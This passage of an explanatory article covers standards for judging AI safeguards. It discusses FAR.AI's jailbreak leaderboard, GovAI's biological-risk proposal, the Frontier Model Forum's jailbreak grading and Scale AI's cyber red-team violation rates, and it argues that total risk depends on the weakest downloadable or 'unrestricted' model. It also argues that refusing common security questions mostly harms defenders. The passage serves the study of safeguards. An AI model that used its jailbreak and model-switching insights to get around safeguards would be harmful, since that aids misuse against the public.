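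The progress has changed the mind of FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, who has studied attacks on AI systems for a decade. Until recently he was fairly pessimistic that defences could work, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview about the leaderboard.

With a fixed standard, a company could train its filters on thousands of combinations of these 67 techniques, pass the test and still be vulnerable to others. FAR.AI wants companies to do this training, which is sensible for a minimum standard. But once they have done it, a good score will be weaker evidence of how a model handles new attacks, so the standard will be useful only if FAR.AI keeps adding attacks. It plans to, and has said a later version may include adaptive attacks.

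### Grading a whole deployment

GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, proposes a broader approach for biological risks in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It asks companies to report results on shared benchmarks, with false positive rates on harmless requests and separate figures for each kind of biological risk. Companies would also report how easily someone can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards. These measures would fill two gaps in FAR.AI's leaderboard, which tests neither harmless requests nor the accuracy of jailbroken answers.

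GovAI also wants a separate assessment for each major way a company offers a model. The same model may have strict filters in a public chatbot and looser ones for vetted scientists, so one score per model can be misleading. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor conversations show how much two uses of the same company's models can differ. FAR.AI tested only the interfaces that companies sell to developers.

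The proposal would make the requirements stricter as models become more helpful to someone working on a biological weapon, and would have companies reassess their safeguards when testers find new flaws. It also includes access for vetted researchers. It sketches "safeguard levels", which GovAI calls preliminary, that would combine filters, access controls and monitoring into a judgement about which kinds of attacker a system can withstand. A level such as "adequate against a lone novice" would be more useful to a regulator than a price in dollars, but harder to verify, because evaluators would have to decide how much weight to give each layer.

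The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has instead proposed grading individual jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the grade depends on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. The scale resembles the one Anthropic proposed after the Amazon report, and is modelled on the system that software companies use to rate security flaws. A grade helps a company decide what to fix first, but it doesn't measure how many jailbreaks remain, which FAR.AI's random search estimates.

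### The weakest available model

An attacker whom one model refuses can try another. If several models would answer a harmful request with probabilities p1, p2, p3 and so on, independently, then

chance that at least one answers = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × ...

Layers in series help the defender because an attacker has to beat all of them, but being able to choose among models helps the attacker, who then has to beat only one.

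Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, has published results from a September test of six models (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). The test used 1,849 human-written prompts that sought help with cyberattacks. Each prompt was a single message, and the set covered 20 tactics for winning the model's cooperation. An answer counted as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, whose weights are free to download, produced a violation on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%.

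Suppose an attacker can use one model that answers 44% of requests and another that answers 1%. The formula gives a 44.6% chance that at least one of them answers a given request. Perfecting the stronger model's safeguards would lower that chance only to 44%, while cutting the weaker model's rate to 16% would lower it to about 17%. The real overlap between models would change these numbers a little, but the total risk would still depend mostly on the worst safeguards.

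FAR.AI's leaderboard understates this problem because all its models are closed. An attacker can easily use a downloadable model instead, as FAR.AI did when it wrote the harmful goals with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that attacks needing little skill succeeded against that model 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One of these attacks was a public jailbreak for the previous version that still worked unchanged.

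Most of the layers in the Minimal Standard can't protect a downloaded model, because its users can leave them out. People who lack the skill to remove a model's refusal training can instead pay for access to a model without the usual restrictions. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, describes a company that sells such access.

For tasks that only the best models can do, safeguards on those models still provide time, which the UK institute calls an adaptation buffer. An attacker who switches to a weaker model also gets weaker help, and Scale AI's violation rates don't measure how good the help was.

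Strict filters on one model achieve much less when many other models can do the same task. Anthropic found that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the exploit that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, so blocking it on Fable 5 protected few people. Oathout and colleagues similarly argue that when a model refuses to explain a common security tool, the defender loses the help while the attacker gets it from a more permissive model.

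A company could use this comparison to decide where false positives are worth accepting. It would run the same dangerous tasks on its own model and on the best downloadable ones, and set its strictest filters where its own model does much better. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever a strong new downloadable model came out.
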